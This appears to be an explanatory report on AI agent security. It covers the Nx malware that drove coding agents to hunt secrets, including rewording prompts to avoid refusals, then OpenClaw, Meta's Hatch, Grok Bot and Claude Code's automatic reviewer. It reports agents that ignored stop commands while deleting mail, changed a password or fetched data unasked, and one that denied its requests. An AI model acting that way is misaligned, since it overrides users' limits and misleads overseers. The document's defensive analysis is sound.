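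The GitHub tokens did much more damage. GitHub took down the public repositories quickly, but this did not cancel the tokens inside them, and Wiz found that almost 90% still worked more than a day later. On 28 August attackers used them to make victims' private repositories public, and GitGuardian counted 82,901 secrets in those. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, an employee at one affected company opened an editor with Nx Console, the script took a GitHub token, and within 72 hours an intruder had used it to gain full administrator rights over the company's Amazon cloud account. The intruder copied files and destroyed production servers and databases. The script had also tried to use an agent on the employee's machine, but the intruder needed only the token.

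### One user number for everybody

Suppose Maya updates Nx that evening. Her shell starts npm, npm starts the script, the script starts her coding agent, and the agent runs a search. All of them run under her user number, so the file check treats the search as if she were looking for a file herself. But she only wanted a newer build tool, and she may not know that an agent is running.

The agent also has little way to tell whether a request comes from the user or from malware. Programmers often start agents from scripts, for example to review every change to a project overnight, and the script supplies the request when it starts the agent. The malware supplied its request in the same way. Because its words came in the user's place, this was not prompt injection, and training a model to put the user's words above outside text does not help against it. Even a model that obeyed its user perfectly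 would have been a confused deputy, using the user's permissions on the malware's behalf.

The model could judge the request only by its content, which was not obviously criminal, since programmers sometimes want a list of configuration files. The attacker also rewrote the request twice in little more than two hours. The second version told the agent that it was taking part in an authorised security test. This seems to have backfired, since Wiz linked that phrase to refusals. The third version dropped the claim and described an ordinary file search.

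The computer did have information that could have distinguished Maya from the malware. Operating systems keep track of which process started which, and when Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions under StepSecurity's monitoring product, the record showed npm starting the script and the script starting GitHub's program. The file check does not use this record, but a monitor can. The monitor needs a rule for which programs may start an agent, though, and editors and test scripts have good reasons to start one. Google Cloud recommends that companies watch agents as closely as administrators' command-line tools, which intruders have long used instead of bringing their own software.

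GitHub's command-line program was as easy for the malware to use as the agents were, and more useful to the attacker. In *Postmortem*, an account of a later attack on Nx, Hsu explained that any process running as the user could get the GitHub token by reading a file, requesting it from GitHub's program or searching the program's memory. In that attack, the malware used a token within 74 seconds of starting. Nx now forbids its staff to use the program directly. Instead, a password manager can supply the token for a single command, so that it isn't stored on disk between uses.

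### Could the malware have done without the agents?

The script could steal secrets without an agent, and it took the most valuable ones that way. It had all of Maya's permissions, so it could open any file the agent could. Programs that search a home folder for keys are old and simple, and they do not refuse or run out of credit. Wiz's article on malware that invokes AI suggests that the attackers would have done better without it and used it mainly for novelty. The agents' searches yielded fewer than 100 working secrets, compared with over 2,000 exposed in all, which supports this view.

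Using agents did give the attacker some advantages. An ordinary search program works from a fixed list of names and places, while a model can make a reasonable guess about an oddly named file. The attacker could also change the search by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, said this took less work than building a scanner, because the agent was already installed, signed in and able to read whatever the developer could. A search by a familiar agent also attracts less suspicion than one by an unknown program, since coding agents routinely read many files. Wiz accepts that this might help malware avoid detection, but neither firm's figures show that it did so here.

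However, the agents were the only part of the attack that could refuse to take part, and GitGuardian called their refusals an unintentional but valuable security control. A refusal protected the files that the agent would have found, but the script already had the tokens by then, and the agent might have complied with a differently worded prompt. Gemini's restriction to one folder was a cruder protection, but it did not depend on how innocent the prompt sounded.

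So the Nx attack is weaker evidence for limiting agents than it first appears. If Maya's agent had been confined to one project, she would still have lost her GitHub and npm tokens. Protecting them would have required limiting the install script, and Google Cloud accordingly recommends package managers that block such scripts, or a sandbox around them. But once the script is confined, an attacker has more reason to use the agent. A script that cannot read Maya's keys could still ask an unconfined agent to fetch them, just as Bob, who had no permission to read a file, got copies from Alice.

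### Later attacks

Attackers have since continued to use coding agents as tools and to target them. In early 2026 someone put malicious code into an editor extension for Trivy, a security scanner. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* records that the code was designed to make a local coding agent collect secrets and send them out, and GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) adds that the results were to go to a GitHub repository, much as with Nx. In May 2026 attackers released a malicious version of Nx Console, which according to StepSecurity also looked for Claude Code's settings file. It infected a GitHub employee's computer, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) put GitHub's loss at about 3,800 internal repositories. Tenable describes two related worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, that edit the settings of Claude Code and Gemini CLI so that the malware runs whenever the user starts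 a session. In October a malicious release of a package from Tensorlake, a company whose service isolates AI agents, reportedly stole configuration files from several AI tools. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the package was installed outside that isolation. The same month, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), researchers described an instruction file, left in a Downloads folder, that was intended to make OpenAI's agent Codex install a malicious package. On 29 October Cursor's marketplace carried a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported that it added the attacker's key to the user's list of permitted logins and reached at most 5,000 Cursor users.

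## OpenClaw: a personal assistant that never logs out

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that a user installs on her own computer and instructs through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The agents in the Nx attack stopped after running a search, but OpenClaw's developers designed it to keep running between requests so that it can act while she is asleep or out. It can have all the inherited authority of a coding agent, plus the use of her mail and other online accounts, and it keeps this access after a task ends.

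### Origin and growth

Peter Steinberger, a programmer, released the assistant in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It was then called Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. It collected over 85,000 stars on GitHub in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports over 360,000 stars by May 2026, the sixth-highest total on the site. Many early users ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and the versions with the most memory sold out, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*.

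Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the project moved to a nonprofit foundation in July. When version 2.0 came out in August, TechSpot judged that the excitement had faded because rivals had copied the design. The remaining users mostly gave it routine jobs, such as watching an inbox or comparing flights. Google, OpenAI and Meta now have their own personal agents, so the design matters more than OpenClaw's own success.

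### How it keeps running

The part that stays running is called the Gateway. It waits for an event, such as a message from the user, a signal from another service or a scheduled time. Suppose Maya sends a message from the bus asking the assistant to move Thursday's dentist appointment. The Gateway checks that she is an approved sender, then assembles the model's input: a description of the assistant's character, notes from its memory, lists of its tools and skills, the recent conversation and the new message. The model calls tools in a loop, as a coding agent does, and Maya gets a reply on her phone when it finishes.

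The schedule can start the same loop without Maya. A user can set jobs to run at fixed times, and a "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals to check whether anything needs doing. The agent may therefore act at three in the morning without a direct request from Maya.

OpenClaw stores its memory in text files and keeps lasting lessons separate from daily notes. A model can only work on a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, OpenClaw replaces older material with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Pirch and colleagues warn that a mistake or an attacker's text can become permanent through compaction.

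Users extend the assistant with skills, which are written instructions for doing something, sometimes with programs attached. The model chooses which tools to use each time it follows a skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions at different times. Skills also come from strangers, and Xataka cites an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in OpenClaw's store.

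To use Maya's accounts, the assistant needs her credentials. According to OpenClaw's security guide, the WhatsApp login, the keys for the model service and transcripts of past sessions are stored in `.openclaw`, a hidden folder in the home folder. A script like the one in the Nx attack could read all of it if it ran under the same user account. Version 2.0 masks credentials to keep them out of the chat history and the model's context. This makes them harder to leak, but the agent can still use them.

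By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as an intentional choice for a single trusted user and not a vulnerability in itself. The sandbox is also off by default.

### Permission profiles on Windows

On Windows, the setup offers three profiles, which *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) describes as follows.

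| Profile | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | See the screen and information about the device, but run no commands |
| Standard | Also run commands, edit files, and convert speech to text and back |
| Full access | Also use the camera, the location and the browser |

The user can adjust each capability separately, for example by always allowing location but requiring approval before every screen capture. This gives far more choice than the nine permission bits. But the profiles cover only functions of the computer, so they don't cover a Gmail token, and they don't expire. The read-only profile is also broader than its name suggests, because an agent that can see the screen can read whatever Maya opens, including her mail.

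The account the agent runs under depends on how Maya installs it. OpenClaw's *Windows* page recommends a Gateway that runs isolated from the user's Windows account, on computers that support this. If she installs from the terminal instead, the Gateway runs under her own account and can start when the computer does, before she has logged in. In this mode, it can't open files that Windows has encrypted for her.

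### The inbox that Summer Yue could not save from her phone

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 Yue had been trying OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it worked well. According to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. It began clearing out the mail. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list.

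At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", and by 6:03 she was writing "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. In a later message, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she said she had killed all the processes on the machine.

It is unclear how much mail she lost. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. Both could be right, because Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days before deleting it permanently. The explanation of the cause comes from Yue herself. She had also removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's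 files, but she told a questioner that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

The reason the stop messages failed is less certain. In the simplified loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the software finishes handling one event before it waits for the next. A stop message may therefore sit in a queue while the model finishes the job that the message was meant to stop. Killing the process worked because it didn't depend on the model reading anything.

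Yue wanted only suggestions, but the access she had given the agent also let it delete mail. The agent's credentials were valid, so Gmail, like Railway's server in Crane's case, could not detect that the agent was going beyond its instructions. Yue's instruction existed only as text in the model's context, so it lasted only as long as the software kept that text. Google also offers programs read-only access to Gmail, which would have blocked the deletions even after the instruction was lost. Yue would then have had to grant more access for the agent to carry out the suggestions she approved.

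The deletions took minutes, but this kind of failure is typical of long-running agents. A short session rarely exceeds the context window, and a user sitting at the computer can close the program.

### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues tested what an attacker could do to OpenClaw and three similar assistants. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite of OpenClaw. Nanobot has a small codebase, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container, with limits on file access and network connections.

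The researchers installed each assistant in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could reset to an identical state before every test. A monitor in the operating system's core checked for the event each attack was meant to cause, such as a change to a protected file, so the researchers did not rely on the assistant's account of what it had done. Five of the 16 attacks came through a malicious skill, and the other 11 came from a "peer", someone allowed to message the assistant. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

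| What the attacks attempted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected or downloaded code (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills and memory (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching protected files, settings and credentials (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sending messages or fetching pages freely (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Altering logs or evading the security audit (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
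| Successful attacks out of 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and one did not apply to Nanobot, because the assistants lacked the features those attacks target. IronClaw therefore scored low partly because it has fewer features to attack. Nanobot did as well as IronClaw, which puts security first, but the researchers had switched on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends, and ran OpenClaw without one. Stealing stored credentials worked only against OpenClaw.

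Some of OpenClaw's weaknesses came from immaturity. Its audit of skills looked for the risky programming command `eval` but detected it only when the brackets that follow were on the same line. Other weaknesses come from the design. All four assistants put trusted and untrusted text into one context and enforce limits on files at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text.

OpenClaw's developers could fairly object to the perfect score. Under their trust model, everyone who can message the assistant shares its authority, and they tell people who don't trust each other to run separate Gateways. They also don't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past some other control. They therefore never undertook to stop one user from reading another's conversations, and that matters little to Maya if she is the only person who messages her assistant. The five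 attacks through skills would still affect her, and several of the others might too if the model followed instructions in a stranger's email as readily as it followed a peer's.

One success in three tries shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would work. The main tests used one open-weight model, a version of Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still succeeded, though some had to be reworded first. The study also predates version 2.0, which included many security changes.

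### What "indefinitely" adds

Many of these weaknesses would exist in an assistant that ran for ten minutes, but leaving one running continuously makes them worse in several ways that need separate remedies.

Standing access is a permission or credential that stays valid after the task it was given for has ended. If Maya connects her airline account in June so that the assistant can change one flight, the connection may still work in December unless someone removes it. Crane lost a database through a token of this kind. An expiry date would limit standing access, but an assistant that checks the mail every morning needs its mail credential each time.

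Stored instructions can also take effect later. In the memory test, a skill tried to write directly into the assistant's memory, and it succeeded on all three assistants where the test applied. A sentence planted on Monday could therefore affect a payment on Friday, when the text it came from is no longer in view and Maya has no reason to connect the two. Restarting the assistant doesn't help, because the memory files are meant to survive a restart. In Yue's case, the software instead dropped a sentence she needed it to keep.

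A permanent assistant also reads more untrusted text. A coding agent mostly reads strangers' text when a task leads to it, while an assistant that watches an inbox reads whatever anyone sends. If Maya receives 50 messages a day, that is more than 18,000 a year. An attacker needs only her address to add one, and can try again with different wording.

Finally, nobody watches the agent for most of the day. *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't*, published by the security company NewCore in November 2026, describes two Grok Bot accounts. Grok Bot is an assistant for businesses from the AI company xAI. According to NewCore, the bots made 31 requests over five days for mail, calendars and other company data that nobody had asked them to fetch, some while the owner's laptop was asleep. One owner had refused the bot's offers to check in regularly four times in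 an afternoon, and it had replied that it would stop offering. The next morning it tried every application it had ever been connected to. When asked, it denied having made any requests.

Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the requests came from xAI's built-in background check-in feature, so the model had probably made a promise about a scheduler it didn't control. xAI has since let organisations turn the feature off, but it stays on by default. NewCore has an interest in the story because it sells the gateway that blocked all 31 requests, and two accounts from its own staff can't show how common this is. No data leaked, but NewCore points out that nobody would have seen the requests without the gateway, which held each one for the owner's approval.

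### The arithmetic of long running

A small risk per action becomes a large one over enough actions. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant takes 200 actions a day and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance that a whole day passes without harm is then 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 98%. In general, if each action has a chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful act in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

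| Chance of harm per action | One day (200 actions) | 30 days (6,000) | One year (73,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 6% | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 7% |

A user will probably see nothing go wrong in a day with the first assistant, but will almost certainly see something go wrong within a year. If the model were ten times as reliable, the risk over a year would still be about one half.

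The formula assumes that the actions are independent, meaning that one harmful act doesn't change the chance of the next, which is doubtful. Once Yue's agent had lost her instruction, every deletion was likely to be another mistake. A poisoned note in memory could likewise corrupt many actions in a row. The first assistant averages 7.3 harmful acts a year. If they always came in runs of 50, there would be a run about once in seven years, and the chance of any harm in a given year would drop to about 14%, but each run would contain 50 harmful acts. The chance of harm per action isn't constant either, since a user may correct a recurring mistake, while an attacker looks for the conditions in which the agent fails.

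This sum depends on how many actions the agent takes, not how many hours it runs. A coding agent that Maya starts every morning and closes every evening would reach the same figure if it took 200 actions a day. Switching an assistant off between tasks therefore helps only to the extent that it prevents actions nobody asked for or means a person is watching the rest. Limiting the damage a single action can do helps whether or not the assistant stays on.

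### Meta's Hatch: harm with access the user had granted

An agent can cause harm without a break-in. In 2026, Meta employees tested a consumer agent, known internally as Hatch, that shops, books restaurants and manages inboxes. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* reported on the tests, and Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* summarises the incidents. In August an employee reported that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without consent. In other tests it sent an email without permission, moved travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing its assigned task, and directed an employee to place an order on a scam website.

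A program that can read Maya's mail may be able to take over accounts she never connected to it, because many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Hatch may not have used a reset link in this case, but Meta's response suggests that the company saw the danger. According to Kumari, Meta added a vault for reset links and login codes, along with a "hard gate" that makes Hatch stop and ask before sensitive actions.

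These are second-hand reports of internal tests, which are meant to find such faults before release, and they don't include how often the faults occurred. But they show that keeping intruders out would not have prevented them, because the employee had given Hatch access to Gmail and the health website received what looked like an ordinary password change. Cybernews mentions a similar case from October, in which an executive connected Grok Bot to a bank account and later found that it had posted his banking details in a company chat channel.

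### Why people want it anyway

Users of such an assistant would object that limiting its permissions, or how long it holds them, takes away what they installed it for. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* found that early adopters praised having a single assistant that worked across all their apps, remembered their projects and acted without waiting for a prompt. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, likewise said that agents have to read files, use credentials and run commands to be useful.

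OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 gives two everyday examples. In one, the assistant watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In the other, the user's brother asks which iPad she bought for their father. At her request, the assistant searches her mail for the receipt and sends him the answer.

Watching for school emails requires permanent access, but only to read one mailbox and write to one chat. Answering the question about the iPad requires reading both mail and messages, but only for a minute or so. Neither task needs broad, permanent access. The assistant has it because the same program has to handle both jobs and hundreds of others that Maya hasn't thought of yet. Asking her to approve each new combination would protect her but take away some of the convenience she wanted.

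### A computer of its own

Many users compromise by giving the assistant a separate computer, often a Mac mini or a rented server. This protects their local files well, because the agent can't delete or leak family photos, tax records or SSH keys that aren't on its machine.

Running the assistant on a separate computer doesn't protect the online accounts it can access. Yue's agent was running on a Mac mini, but the mail it targeted was in her Gmail account, and a credential works from any computer. The separate machine even made the incident slightly worse, because Yue had to reach it before she could stop the agent.

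| What Maya wants to protect | Does a separate computer protect it? |
|---|---|
| Files on her laptop | Yes, unless she shares or synchronises them |
| Passwords and keys stored on her laptop | Yes, unless she copies them to the new machine |
| Mail, calendar and cloud files | No, if she connects her own accounts |
| Other accounts that accept resets by email | No, if the assistant can read her mail |
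| Other devices on her home network | Only if she separates the networks |

Users can also undo the separation by accident. OpenClaw lets them pair other computers with the Gateway so the assistant can use a Mac's screen or run commands on it. The security guide calls this remote code execution on the Mac. If Maya pairs her laptop and allows commands, the assistant regains much of the access it lost by running on a second computer.

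For company assistants, OpenClaw's guide recommends a dedicated machine and dedicated accounts, and warns against signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts. For a private user, this would mean giving the assistant its own email address and forwarding only what it needs. That would have protected Yue's main inbox, because the agent could have deleted only its own copies. But an assistant with its own address can't tidy Maya's inbox or answer as her. A dedicated account can also accumulate secrets. In one of Meta's tests, Hatch revealed a password stored in a Gmail account set aside for it.

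## Claude Code's approval prompts and its automatic reviewer

OpenClaw runs commands without asking unless the user changes its settings. Claude Code at first asked for the user's permission by default before nearly every command. Since August 2026, a second model has made most of those decisions on several of Anthropic's plans. User approval and review by a second model both add a check before the agent acts, but the agent keeps all its permissions.

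### Approval prompts and the mode that skips them

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Suppose Maya asks Claude Code to fix her failing test and the model generates a shell command. The software around the model shows her the command and runs it only if she agrees. She has to work out for herself what the command would do. A prompt in Tassos's case would have shown `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which a casual developer could easily misread.

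Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several modes, which differ in what the agent may do without a prompt. These are the main ones.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Also editing, moving, copying and deleting files in the project folder |
| Auto | Whatever the automatic reviewer allows, plus reading and most edits in the project folder |
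| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Users can add their own rules. An allow rule lets a specified command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command even in bypass mode.

The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option turns on bypass mode. Anthropic warns that this mode gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions, and that people should use it only inside a container or virtual machine. Even in this mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command it recognises as deleting the home folder or a whole drive, so it would probably have asked before a deletion like the one Tassos suffered. Auto mode sends the same deletion to the reviewer instead of the user.

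### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many people have stopped reading the prompts, which is called approval fatigue.

A careful user would approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve prompts without reading them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judges each one correctly approves 99.9% of them, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's tests, so it may approve a larger share of ordinary work than people do, although the tests covered a different mix of actions.

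Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of requests for single actions. People evidently read the plans. But they can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, and few of those reasons apply to a command that runs tests.

The settings people choose are better evidence that prompts wear them down. In June 2026, almost half of active terminal users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered Python or Node, which can run any program, so they allowed almost everything. About 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in containers, as Anthropic advises, but the company doesn't report how many. In the others, the user's care in reading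 prompts made no difference, because bypass mode skips them.

### What the reviewer receives and what it blocks

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the automatic reviewer on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan. All users could turn it on from 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. In October Anthropic also announced the reviewer as the default for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

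When the agent requests an action in auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, ignoring allow rules broad enough to let any program run. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except edits to certain protected files, including shell start-up files and Git's records. The reviewer decides on the rest, which is mostly shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project.

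The reviewer is also a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. In the design Anthropic described in March, it first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If its first answer is to block the action, it reasons through the case and decides again.

The reviewer bases its decisions on the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, which keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the reviewer. A separate scan checks those results and warns the agent about anything that looks like prompt injection.

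Without the results of the agent's earlier commands, the reviewer can lack facts it needs to judge the next one. Suppose Maya asks the agent to cancel her job on a shared cluster, and the agent lists the jobs and picks one. The reviewer sees the command, which includes the job's name, but not the list. It can't tell whether the job is Maya's, or whether the agent made up the name.

The default rules block many actions, such as running code straight from the internet, sending out sensitive data, and destroying files that existed before the session. One rule blocks the agent from deleting stored data that it didn't create and the user didn't name. The deletion at Railway fits that rule well, although this reviewer wasn't involved because Crane's agent ran in Cursor. The reviewer lets the agent install packages that the project already lists, read a `.env` file, and send the credentials in it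 to the services they belong to.

A direct request from the user can override many of the rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. A few rules, including the one against sending secrets out, apply whatever the user says. Maya can also state a limit, such as that the agent must not upload anything until she has looked at it. The reviewer should then block uploads that it would normally allow. But this limit exists only in the conversation, so compaction can remove it, as it removed Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

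When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user. Auto mode resumes once she approves an action. She can also write an ask rule, which always leaves the decision to her. If a script started the run, there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't happen.

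In most sessions, the only reason Claude Code shows for a block is "Blocked by classifier". Maya can print and edit the full list of rules, but she can't see which of them led to a particular decision.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic commissioned a study to find out whether people or the automatic reviewer caught more of the dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, so their own projects were not at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also had the automatic reviewer judge the same commands.

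The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were caught by both, by only the testers, by only the reviewer, and by neither.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
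| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester's check to the reviewer's would have caught only six more dangerous commands. People also caught a smaller share of these commands as the prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because every tester faced a command that a careful reader should have refused. But Anthropic makes the reviewer, and it published the result when announcing the change that the result supports. The announcement doesn't list the commands or include the number of harmless commands that the reviewer blocked in the study. That number matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

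The testers may not have behaved like people at their own computers either. They had no files to lose, and the study paid them to work through a session. Maya might read more carefully with her photos at stake, or less carefully after months of harmless prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who approve without reading get there sooner. Randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt would remove that doubt, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor did.

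Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For example, people might keep manual approval for the riskiest jobs, which would produce a gap like this even if both methods worked equally well.

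### Why the reviewer missed 17% in one test and 81% in another

In earlier tests, from March, the reviewer assessed 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work and blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push.

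If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks will be mistakes even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. At the March rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. A user who finds that five blocks in six were unnecessary may start overriding them without much thought, which would bring back some of the fatigue that auto mode was meant to reduce.

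An independent test in April found a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request had a clear purpose, but its limits were often vague. They varied how specific the wording was, how many items it could match and how much damage a mistake would do. Each session ran in a container with simulated tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the request. The reviewer let 115 of those 142 through, or 81%.

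| Test | What counted as dangerous | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions on items that the request didn't cover | 81% |

Part of the difference comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual tool for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. Auto mode allows edits inside the project because the user can normally undo them through version control, the saved history of the code. Claude Code let through all 51 edits of this kind, out of 142 unsafe actions in total. But the reviewer also missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did judge, so the unreviewed edits explain only a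 small part of the difference.

The choice of tasks explains more. The commands in Anthropic's August study looked dangerous to anyone who read them, while Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden items side by side. In one task, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but must leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone. The two commands look equally harmless, and the reviewer hasn't seen the list of jobs it would need to tell them apart. The reviewer caught commands more often when they affected many items, and the researchers suspect that it reacts to the number of items without checking whether each one is allowed.

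The tests also labelled dangerous actions differently. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so each was bad enough for a person to notice. Ji and colleagues used a fixed rule that counted an action as unsafe if it touched anything that didn't match the ticket, owner and environment in the request. A model classified each action, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. This method catches small errors that an employee might never have reported.

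The researchers warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%. They tested one model on artificial tasks, and Anthropic has since added rules, including one against commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the user named. But together the tests suggest that the reviewer is good at stopping commands that look dangerous and poor at spotting ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, which include many honest mistakes. Blocking more actions wouldn't be a simple fix, because the reviewer also stopped 32% of the safe actions it judged in this test. Agents completed 33% of the tasks safely with the reviewer and 30% without it.

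Anthropic also had outsiders test the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into real coding sessions, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with approvals off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex lowered the attack success rate more, from 19% with full access to 5.8%. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version, which could change that result.

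### Many prompts or an opaque reviewer

Other companies offer much the same choice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) studied 21 proposals for giving users control over agents' permissions and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. For each agent, they set the available permissions, gave it tasks that needed them, and then checked whether withdrawing the permissions worked.

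The commercial agents tended towards two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission, and the user could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permissions for the user to set. Codex asked by default and offered an automatic reviewer, but the user had to turn it on for every tool in a session or for none.

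In the researchers' tests, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking for approval, even though the setting was "Needs approval". It responded that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. The other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require their approval for every draft.

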